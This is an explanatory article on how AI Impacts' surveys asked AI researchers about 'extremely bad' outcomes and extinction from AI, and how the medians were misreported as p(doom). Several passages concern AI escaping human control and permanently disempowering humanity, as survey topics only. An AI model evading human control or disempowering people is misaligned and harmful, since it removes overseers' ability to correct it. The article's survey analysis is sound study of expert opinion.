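# The "extremely bad outcome" question in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

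## The five-outcome question and its first results, 2012 to 2019

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts of people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of the questions are about dates, such as when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestseller or outdo people at everything. One is about what happens afterwards, and respondents answer it by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2016 the median probability for the worst outcome was 5%. AI Impacts kept the wording in 2022 and 2023 and got the same median, which people now widely quote as AI researchers' estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity.

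### What respondents read

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asks respondents to "assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist". It then asks how positive or negative they expect the overall impact of this to be "on humanity" and "in the long run". Respondents answer by assigning probabilities, which must add to 100%, to five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", for which the survey gives the example of rapid growth in human flourishing, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are "on balance good", "on balance bad" and, in the middle, "more or less neutral". Someone who is hopeful but a little worried might answer 30%, 40%, 15%, 10% and 5%, going from the best outcome to the worst.

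The survey defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore ways in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror. They are also asked to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI exists once such machines are possible, even if nobody uses them.

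AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows the definition directly above the question. The question was the third of seven parts in a survey that took about 12 minutes. The organisers warned on the opening page that many questions involved substantial uncertainty, and asked people for their "current best guesses".

Respondents answer on the assumption that HLMI will exist. A researcher might think that HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing and, if it does exist, a 10% chance of turning out extremely badly. That researcher should answer 10%, even though they see only a 5% overall chance of disaster from HLMI.

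The question also has no deadline, so a catastrophe in 2300 counts as much as one in 2060. "In the long run" starts whenever HLMI arrives, and according to AI Impacts, respondents in 2016 gave a median of 40 years until an even chance of HLMI.

Extinction is only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A respondent could equally have had in mind a permanent tyranny or a collapse of civilisation that some people survive, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. They also cannot tell what cause the respondent had in mind, because the "overall impact" of HLMI includes both machines that escape human control and governments that misuse obedient machines.

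P(doom) is the field's informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term has no agreed definition or time limit. Respondents to the five-outcome question assume that HLMI will exist, which is at least one difference from most versions of p(doom).

### The poll of 2012 and 2013

AI Impacts adapted the question from an earlier poll. Müller and Bostrom, then philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported on it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Like the later question, Question 4 asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes. The form showed a running total that changed from red to green when the numbers added up. The worst option was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

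The questionnaire went to four quite different groups, and 170 of the 549 people replied. These are their mean probabilities for the worst option:

| Group | Replied | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Participants of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
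| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

The overall 18% depends a good deal on who was in the sample. Participants of the artificial general intelligence conferences supplied more than two fifths of the replies and were the most worried. They believe that the field should return to building machines with broad, human-like ability. Weighting each group equally would have given a mean of 14%. Müller and Bostrom point to the gap between the two "theoretical" groups at the top of the table and the two "technical" groups below them.

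Some people also rejected the survey altogether. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, declined to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 non-respondents to answer, to find out whether their views differed, and got three replies. They used these only to compare forecasts of when HLMI would arrive, so the check doesn't test the 18% figure.

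### What the 2016 survey changed

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first ESPAI in May and June 2016 with three academic collaborators. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, based their definition of HLMI on the Oxford one, but they made it stricter, and that was one of four changes that affect the five-outcome question:

- The definition of HLMI. For Müller and Bostrom it was a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In 2016 machines had to beat human workers at every task, and on cost as well.
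- The label of the worst option. "Existential catastrophe" became "e.g. human extinction". In Bostrom's writings an existential catastrophe is one that either ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and in 2012 the term stood in the brackets as a gloss on the whole option. The "e.g." of 2016 leaves the boundary to the respondent.
- The population. Instead of four mixed groups, the organisers invited everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main conferences in machine learning (NIPS has since become NeurIPS).
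- The statistic. Müller and Bostrom gave means for this question, although they gave medians for nearly everything else. Grace and colleagues gave medians.

The drop from 18% to 5% is not evidence that experts became less worried between 2013 and 2016. The switch from a mean to a median could alone explain much of it, because a few very high answers raise a mean but have little effect on a median. The change in who was surveyed probably lowered the figure too, since the most worried group of 2012 was no longer a separate group in the sample. The new definition may have raised it, if people expect more powerful machines to have more extreme effects. The two headline figures alone are not enough to separate these effects.

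### Results of the 2016 survey

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors, of whom 352 responded, a rate of 21%. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, instead gives 355, the number of researchers who answered the five-outcome question. The count of 352 probably leaves out some people who answered that question but didn't finish the survey. This would fit with Grace's remark that a quarter of those who agreed to take the survey never reached the question, and with the demographic comparison in Grace and colleagues' paper, which covers 406 respondents.

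The organisers offered money and kept the invitation vague so that people's views about AI risk would not determine whether they took part. Grace and colleagues also used public profiles to compare respondents with 399 authors who had not responded. They judged the differences small, although respondents had spent fewer years in the field on average (8.6 against 11.1) and had fewer citations.

The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". The typical respondent thought a good outcome was much more likely than a bad one but did not rule out an extremely bad one.

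Grace was unsure from the start how much to make of the last number. In a June 2017 blog post, which AI Impacts quotes on its page about the survey, she wrote that it was especially notable for scientists to give such odds to a project they know well, but added that this "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". The worry is reasonable, because someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched but possible has to write some number, and might naturally write 5% to mean "small" even if they would prefer one in a thousand on reflection. The 2016 answers do not show how many respondents did this.

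### Median, mean and share

Three different summaries of the same answers appear in discussions of these surveys, and they are easy to mix up. Take nine imaginary respondents who give the worst outcome these probabilities, in per cent:

0, 0, 1, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50

The median is the middle answer, the fifth of the nine, which is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by nine, which is 11%. Four of the nine people, or 44%, give 10% or more. All three figures describe the group correctly, so a writer who wants to reassure or alarm readers can choose among them. If the most worried person's answer changes from 50% to 95%, the mean rises to 16%, but the median and the share giving 10% or more do not change.

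In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace (2023) warns against misreading a median of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. In 2016, 3% of researchers thought such an outcome at least as likely as not.

The five medians from 2016 add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. This is possible because each option's median is calculated separately, and the respondent with the middle answer for one option is usually not the one with the middle answer for the next. For example, if three people choose among good, neutral and bad, and each puts 100% on a different option, every option receives the answers 0%, 0% and 100%. All three medians are then 0%, and so is their sum. The means are 33% each and add up to 100%, as means always do apart from rounding.

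The medians for "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" therefore cannot be added to get a typical 15% for a bad future of either kind. Müller and Bostrom could add their figures of 13% and 18% because those were means, and they reported a chance of about one in three that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad.

### The 2019 survey and its 2%

A different team, which included two of the 2016 collaborators, ran the next survey to use the question. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) contacted 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, mostly in autumn 2019, and 524 (20%) responded. They also contacted the 352 respondents from 2016 again to see whether they had changed their minds, and 84 replied. Across the two samples, 373 people answered the five-outcome question.

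| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |

Most of the later respondents were judging a different event, so the fall from 5% to 2% doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become less worried. Zhang and colleagues left the question itself almost unchanged but gave the new sample another definition of HLMI, now short for "human-level machine intelligence". It required machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The list of tasks came from O\*NET, a database of what existing occupations involve. This definition is less demanding than the 2016 one, which required machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply than people. A respondent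 could think the newly defined machines less likely to cause a catastrophe than the ones described in 2016 without being any less worried about AI.

Only the recontacted group saw the old definition, and their answers are the best available test. Zhang and colleagues scored each person's overall outlook from −2 (certain of "extremely bad") to +2 (certain of "extremely good"). Among the 68 people they could compare across the two years, the average moved by less than 0.01. In the full samples it rose from about 0.52 to about 0.6, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). People who saw the old definition in 2019 were somewhat more pessimistic than those who saw the new one, but not significantly so.

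This evidence does not prove that the definition caused the drop. The outlook score combines all five options, so a change in the worst one might not show up in it, and the panel had only 68 people. If respondents expected milder effects from weaker machines, the median for "extremely good" might also have fallen, but it did not. The mean for "extremely bad" in 2019 was 7%, close to the 8% that the most-cited authors gave in Müller and Bostrom's poll, though the definitions and labels differ there too.

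AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) calls the 2019 question "similar but non-identical" and treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own. The 2022 survey restored the old definition and asked a new set of NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median answer was again 5%. If concern had really fallen by 2019, it would have had to rise again within three years. That is possible, but the change of definition is a simpler explanation for the lower 2019 figure.

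## The explicit extinction questions and the surveys of 2022 to 2024

When AI Impacts reran the survey in the summer of 2022, it added two questions that explicitly mention extinction. Grace explains that AI Impacts wanted to check whether respondents were counting many outcomes milder than extinction as "extremely bad". In October 2023, AI Impacts asked both questions again and added a third.

### The new wordings

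The new questions all ask for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

- The general question (2022 and 2023) is about "future AI advances" causing this.
- The control question (2022 and 2023) is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The 100-year question (2023 only) repeats the general question but adds "within the next 100 years".

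AI Impacts showed each respondent only one of these questions, chosen at random. None of them includes an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist. In the 2022 questionnaire that AI Impacts released, the extinction questions come near the end and have a single box for a percentage, whereas the five-outcome question has five boxes, each starting at 0, with a running total underneath.

### Results in 2022 and 2023

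For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added four venues to NeurIPS and ICML and got 2,778 respondents, nearly four times the 738 in 2022.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Five-outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
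| General question | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | not given |
| General question | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control question | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | not given |
| Control question | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year question | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 25% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of zero, while nearly half gave it 10% or more.

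### Why the median stood still while the mean fell

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Very high answers probably became rarer too. By Grace's count, 9% of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance, while in 2023 only about one in ten gave it 25% or more.

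The median did not reflect any of this because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth gave 5% or slightly more. In a ranking of all answers from lowest to highest, this group runs from about the 42nd to the 62nd percentile, so the median falls well inside it. In 2022 the median was at the group's upper edge, and it would have been 10% if roughly a dozen more of the 559 respondents had written 10% instead of 5%.

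Most of the lost probability went to the less extreme outcomes. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reported means of 29% for "on balance good" (up from 26% in 2022), 21% for "more or less neutral" (up from 18%) and 18% for "on balance bad" (up from 17%). The mean for "extremely good" barely changed, from 24% to 23%.

Answers to the extinction questions don't support the conclusion that researchers had become less worried. The mean for the general question rose by half a point, and the mean for the control question fell by about one point. The 2022 samples for these questions were small, and the published standard deviations imply a margin of error of roughly four points either way on each change, so a modest fall is possible. A general drop in worry of five points would probably have shown up in at least one of the two questions.

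Some of the fall may instead come from differences between the two surveys:

- Venues. Grace and colleagues report that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample had very similar opinions to the full sample. However, the detailed comparison in the paper's journal version covers forecast dates for AI milestones, not the five-outcome question.
- Who answered. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the five-outcome question, against 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023, when the software did not let people skip it. If less worried people were more likely to be missing in 2022, the 14% was too high.
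- Order. AI Impacts changed the order of the questions, so different topics came before this one.

### The control question's higher median

In both years, the median answer to the control question was twice the median answer to the general question, even though the control question is narrower. It covers only extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI. The general question also covers other ways AI advances could cause these outcomes, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons that work as intended. People who reason consistently should therefore give the control question a probability no higher than the one they give the general question.

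AI Impacts suggested two explanations in 2022. One was noise, because two different, small groups answered the questions. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge something likely because it fits a familiar picture. AI escaping human control is a well-known story, so respondents may find it easier to believe than a general statement that AI advances will cause a catastrophe.

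The 2023 results make noise a much weaker explanation. The samples were several times larger, the medians were again 5% and 10%, and the means were 3.2 points apart. Based on the published standard deviations, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The wording probably matters, although neither survey tested why. One possible explanation is the representativeness heuristic. Another is that some respondents, reading in a hurry, gave the probability that humans will be unable to control advanced AI and overlooked that the question is about this *causing* a catastrophe. That is only a guess, but it would explain the higher answers.

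The effect is also smaller than it looks from the medians. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the general question, and 51% did so on the control question. Because 50% falls between those shares, a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The doubling doesn't mean that researchers think a loss-of-control catastrophe is twice as likely as an AI catastrophe of any kind.

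This puzzle affects one of the arguments for the 5% figure. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* about the survey, Grace combines the answers to all three extinction questions. Someone who gives at least 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years, or to one caused by loss of control, must also give at least 5% to a catastrophe at any time and from any AI cause. She infers that the median researcher puts the overall risk at 5% or more. Her reasoning is valid but assumes that respondents are consistent across wordings, and answers to the control question show that as a group they are not. The conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, though, because the 1,321 people who answered the general question gave a median of 5%.

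### Why "extremely bad" got less than extinction or disempowerment

In 2023 respondents gave extinction or disempowerment from AI an average probability of 16%, but gave "extremely bad" outcomes of any kind only 9%. If permanent disempowerment is extremely bad, the second average should have been at least 16%. Different samples cannot explain the discrepancy, because everyone received the five-outcome question and nearly everyone answered one of the extinction questions at the end.

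The gap was much smaller in 2022, when the figures were 15.7% and 14%. The small sample makes the 15.7% uncertain by three or four points, but the gap seems to have grown, so a good explanation should account for the growth as well as the gap.

The answer format could account for some of the gap. A person with no firm view who has to split 100% among five options might start from 20% each and adjust. When asked about a single event that either happens or doesn't, the same person might start closer to 50%. Psychologists call this pull towards an even split partition dependence. Support theory also predicts that people find an event less likely when they see the alternatives listed, and the five-outcome question lists four. AI Impacts did not test either idea on its respondents, so applying them here is an inference.

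The distribution of answers is reasonably consistent with an effect of question format. The median was 5% for both the general question and "extremely bad", so the difference is mostly in the high answers. At least a quarter of respondents gave the general question 19% or more, whereas only about a tenth gave "extremely bad" 25% or more. A respondent can answer 50% to the general question without having to divide the rest among four other outcomes. But respondents also had to split 100% across the outcomes in 2022, so the format cannot explain why the gap grew.

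The assumption of HLMI makes the puzzle worse. Let C be an extinction-or-disempowerment catastrophe caused by AI. A person's overall probability of C is an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each is:

P(C) = P(C if HLMI exists) × P(HLMI exists) + P(C if it never does) × P(it never does)

Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing and gives C a 9% chance if it does. The HLMI case contributes 7.2 percentage points to the overall probability of C. To reach 16%, the other case must contribute 8.8 points, which requires a 44% chance of C if HLMI never arrives. The respondent would have to consider weaker machines about five times as dangerous as HLMI. A few people may think something like this, for example because they expect AI-designed pathogens to kill everyone before HLMI exists, but it is hard to believe that the average respondent does.

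Question order is a more promising explanation for the growth, although the extinction questions came at the end in both years. In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, they follow the questions on AI safety, one of which summarises an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that capable machines with slightly wrong goals could do great damage. Reading that argument might raise people's estimates.

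The questions before the five-outcome question did change. In 2022 they were about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement and leaves people far behind. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, half of the respondents first answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks. The earlier questions might have brought extreme futures to mind and the later ones milder harms, which would match the shift from extreme to middling outcomes between the two surveys. This is speculation, but someone could test it with the public dataset by comparing the randomly chosen half who saw the everyday risks with the half who did not.

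Finally, some respondents may not think of disempowerment as extremely bad. If machines made all the important decisions forever but people lived comfortably, a researcher might call this permanent and severe disempowerment and still rate it "on balance bad", or even "on balance good". The averages are consistent with this, since "on balance bad" received 18% in 2023. It would support this explanation if the dataset showed that people who assigned more probability to extinction or disempowerment than to "extremely bad" also assigned a lot to "on balance bad".

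No single explanation accounts for all the results. It seems most likely that the format produced some gap in both years and that the changed order or sample widened it in 2023.

### Dietterich's objection to assuming HLMI

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some questions tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thinks almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

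He is right about the five-outcome question, and anyone who quotes its 5% without mentioning the assumption is misquoting it.

The objection does not explain the 5% median, however, because the general question contains no such assumption and its median was also 5%. Its mean was higher than the five-outcome question's. If the assumption had inflated the answers, removing it should have lowered them.

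This evidence is good but imperfect, because respondents had already answered a question that assumed HLMI before they reached the extinction questions, and some may have kept that assumption in mind. The phrase "future AI advances" also implies that there will be some. A cleaner test would be to ask a random group of respondents the general question at the start of the survey, before any mention of HLMI.

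Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that its questions about extinction do not specify a mechanism, and that it is unclear what the hypothetical AI could do and when. The control and 100-year questions address a small part of this objection, since one gives a broad cause and the other a deadline.

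The deadline made little difference. The mean was 14.4% with it and 16.2% without it. Perhaps respondents expect any catastrophe to come within a century, which would be reasonable given that their combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

### What respondents mean by "extremely bad"

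AI Impacts added the extinction questions to settle what "extremely bad" means. Grace guessed in 2023 that a lot of the probability on "extremely bad" referred to extinction-level disasters, because the medians for the two kinds of question were so similar. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues still write that the similarity "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment.

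Similar medians are fairly weak evidence that respondents treated the two questions as being about the same thing. A researcher might answer the five-outcome question with a global dictatorship in mind and give it 5%, then read the general question, think of extinction for the first time, and give that 5% as well. The two answers would match but refer to different events. The means for 2023 were 9% and 16%, a difference one would not expect if respondents had treated the questions as the same.

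Grace was more cautious in the FAQ that month, where she listed among the survey's main limitations that it is "not entirely clear" what sort of extremely bad outcomes experts imagine. Part of the problem is that the newer questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction. AI Impacts included disempowerment to count every scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

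Grace thinks the fraction may be low. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. This is not strong evidence either, but it is some reason not to read the number as a risk of extinction.

The journal paper and the FAQ don't quite contradict each other, because "extremely bad" could mostly mean extinction or disempowerment even if extinction is only a small part of that. The distinction hardly matters for some purposes, since a permanent loss of control over humanity's future might be about as bad as extinction. But it does matter for a headline that says AI researchers see a 5% chance of human *extinction*. No ESPAI question up to 2023 asked about extinction alone, so the surveys cannot support that headline.

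### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey for a fourth time in 2024. The FAQ of October 2025 listed the results as "coming soon", but they were still unpublished in spring 2026 and don't appear to have come out since, so the 2023 figures remain the latest.

The 2024 answers could help explain the puzzles from 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts says its questions have been almost entirely identical every year. If the mean for "extremely bad" stayed near 9% in 2024, the 14% mean in 2022 would look more like a result of that year's smaller sample or different question order. If the mean rose again while answers to the extinction questions stayed the same, the five-outcome question would look unstable, and its mean would be a poor guide to whether researchers are becoming more or less worried.

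## How the medians came to be quoted as p(doom) figures

The five-outcome question made at least one headline soon after the 2016 results came out. In *There's a 5% Chance A.I. Leads to Extinction-Level Disaster*, an article for the website Inverse, Lubin defined HLMI correctly, listed all five outcomes, and ended by noting that there was also a 20% chance of things turning out extremely well. The full article gave a fair picture of the result, but the headline didn't mention that respondents were assuming HLMI, or that extinction was only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

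Lubin also wrote that researchers gave these probabilities "on average", although the figures are medians.

The survey's lead organiser made the link to p(doom) in a blog post for readers who mostly knew the term. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) summarised the five-outcome result as "P(extremely bad outcome)=5%" and the two new extinction questions as "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". Footnotes gave the exact wording of both questions, but the main text called the outcome "x-risk" (existential risk) for one and "human extinction" for the other, although both ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One reader commented that the two medians had not seemed surprising at first, because existential risk is a broader category than extinction. Summaries were therefore already leaving out disempowerment before the figures reached a wide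 audience.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The number that became famous in spring 2023 was 10%, not 5%. On 9 March, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma* to technology leaders at a private gathering in San Francisco. The two founded and run the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit then best known for criticizing social media. They told the audience that half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more, and then asked who would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of going down. A little later, though, they said they were not there to talk about an AI apocalypse.

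The recording of the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), has more than three million views on YouTube, and its description cites AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey. The Center also released the talk as a podcast episode on 24 March. The episode's page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the claim as the first of its "major takeaways".

The same day, the two men and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published an essay in the New York Times, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). It opened with the plane and then described the survey behind it. According to the essay, the survey covered "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, and half of them gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", from future AI systems.

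The talk and the essay make different claims. Of the extinction questions in the 2022 survey, only the one about inability to control AI had a median of 10%. Sundin reported in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for Warp News, that 162 people answered that question and exactly half of them, 81, gave 10% or more. The talk therefore described the right question but left out disempowerment. The essay included disempowerment but left out the inability to control AI, so it gave the control question's result with wording close to that of the general question. The general question had 149 answers and a median of 5%, so fewer than half of those people gave 10% or more, though perhaps not many fewer, since Grace remarked at the time that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

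The "over 700" is also wrong for this claim, because it refers to the 738 people who answered at least part of the survey. The survey covered people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, whether or not they worked for a leading AI company.

Sundin, one of the critics, wrongly gives the question a response rate of 4% by dividing the 162 answers by the 4,271 people contacted. AI Impacts put the question to only a subset of participants, so the low figure doesn't mean that nearly everyone refused to answer. But with only 162 answers, the "half" has a margin of sampling error of about eight percentage points either way.

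The journalist Kara Swisher raised the same problem with Harris in an interview before the essay appeared. According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, she pointed out that the claim came from around 150 responses, and he replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast adds that 3% of the experts contacted and 20% of the respondents answered the question. Those percentages match the 149 people who answered the general question, but the claim is based on the answers of the 162.

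Harris and Raskin could have made nearly the same point with the five-outcome question. In 2022, 48% of the 559 people who answered it gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. "Nearly half" is only slightly less striking than "half", and the figure is based on more than three times as many answers. Raskin used this result in a television interview with Lester Holt. In the transcript, posted online as *Video Link*, Holt says that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". His description is accurate except that it omits the question's assumption that HLMI will exist.

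The five-outcome question would also have suited the plane comparison better. An engineer who gives a plane a 10% chance of crashing assumes that it will fly, just as respondents to the five-outcome question assume that HLMI will exist. Sundin raises a different objection to the comparison, which is that nobody in 2023 had built the "plane" or had a blueprint for it, so asking researchers about the risk was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. The objection is weaker today because AI has advanced a great deal since then, but it was a fair description of what respondents in 2022 had to go on.

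The number held up when AI Impacts repeated the control question in 2023. Of the 661 people who answered, 51% gave a probability of 10% or more. The main fault in the claim was its wording, which got looser as the claim spread. Sundin quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who wrote in Time that half of the field puts the risk of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or more, a version that omits both loss of control and disempowerment.

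Sundin also shows that the same survey can produce an optimistic headline. The mean probabilities for the two good outcomes in 2022 were 24% and 26%, so he suggests, not seriously, that "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" is an equally fair summary. That headline exaggerates by counting "on balance good" as paradise, but equating "extremely bad" with extinction is also an exaggeration, though a smaller one.

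### The headlines of January 2024

The results of the 2023 survey appeared in a preprint in January 2024, and this time it was the 5% that journalists picked up. Scientific American described the headlines as variations on one theme, that researchers think there is a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity. The coverage changed the meaning of the results in several ways:

- A median became an average. IT Brew's *Researchers guess likelihood of your AI nightmares coming true* reported "an average estimate of 5%" for human extinction. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, quoted the general question in full but called its 5% the "mean prediction", and did the same for the 100-year question. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, so both articles made the average researcher look much less worried than the answers show.
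- Disempowerment disappeared. An example is the headline of Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. The extinction questions all cover disempowerment as well.
- One question's number ended up on another question. Gizmodo's first sentence gives a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That describes the control question, which had a median of 10%. The New York Times essay had made the opposite mistake, putting the control question's higher number on the broader wording.
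- The assumption of HLMI was lost. This is an error only if the 5% comes from the five-outcome question, and most short reports don't make clear whether it does.
- "At least 10%" became "more than 10%". Felton quotes a sentence from the preprint according to which up to 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10 percent chance". This cannot be right, because the highest median was 10%, so at most half of the respondents can have gone above it. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues write that between 38% and 51% gave "at least a 10% chance", depending on the question. The difference matters because so many people answer with exactly 10%.

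Two writers can also correctly report different figures for the 100-year question, because the mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%. A reader who sees both figures without those labels might conclude that researchers had become almost three times as worried, or that one of the writers was wrong.

None of these articles made the mistake Grace had warned about in 2023, of reading the median as 5% of researchers.

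Some outlets reported the results more accurately. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept a condition, "if it ever becomes more intelligent than humans", and reported that a majority gave a probability of 5% or more, as 58% did on the five-outcome question. But "superintelligence" usually means machines far beyond human ability, which is not quite the same as HLMI, and "extinction-level event" is narrower than "extremely bad".

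TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile from later in 2024, has one of the best brief versions. It reports that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". This wording avoids "median", which many readers would skip over or take to mean average, and makes clear that 5% was the lowest estimate in that majority.

The result isn't reassuring even when it is worded correctly. Grace said "I think it's totally bad news" when IT Brew asked her whether 5% was good or bad news.

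### P(doom) in the news of 2026

In September 2026, individual researchers brought p(doom) to a much larger public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post on X accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post got more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

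Axios also used an aircraft comparison, asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The 10% in the 2023 comparison had come from a survey of conference authors, but by the time of the Axios piece, senior people at AI companies were giving such figures as their own estimates.

A companion article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), explains p(doom) by listing what well-known people have said. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, declined to give a number but thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Neither Axios article cites a survey.

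These numbers don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger's estimate is for literal extinction within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", with no deadline. The median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes also has no deadline, and it assumes HLMI. Lists of p(doom) values can lead readers to rank these numbers together, which mixes up differences of opinion with differences in the question.

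### Why a group's median is not a person's p(doom)

Even if the questions were worded identically, a survey median would be a different kind of number from Hinton's 10% to 20%. Hinton can explain what he means by his estimate and change it when he learns something new. He has also told CNN that people who give such numbers are "really just making a wild guess". A median is the middle answer in a ranking, so no respondent can explain it on behalf of the group, and respondents may disagree widely. "AI researchers think the risk is 5%" wrongly implies a shared view. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 9% gave it at least a 50% chance.

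The median is also not obviously the right number to use when making a decision. Suppose a minister has no idea which of the 2,704 respondents in 2023 to believe, so she decides to pick one at random and adopt that person's answer. Before she picks, her own probability of an extremely bad outcome should be the average of all the answers, which is 9%, or 16% for the general question. The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, but it gives no extra weight to people who are very worried. She might reasonably want both numbers, though neither is the field's single p(doom).

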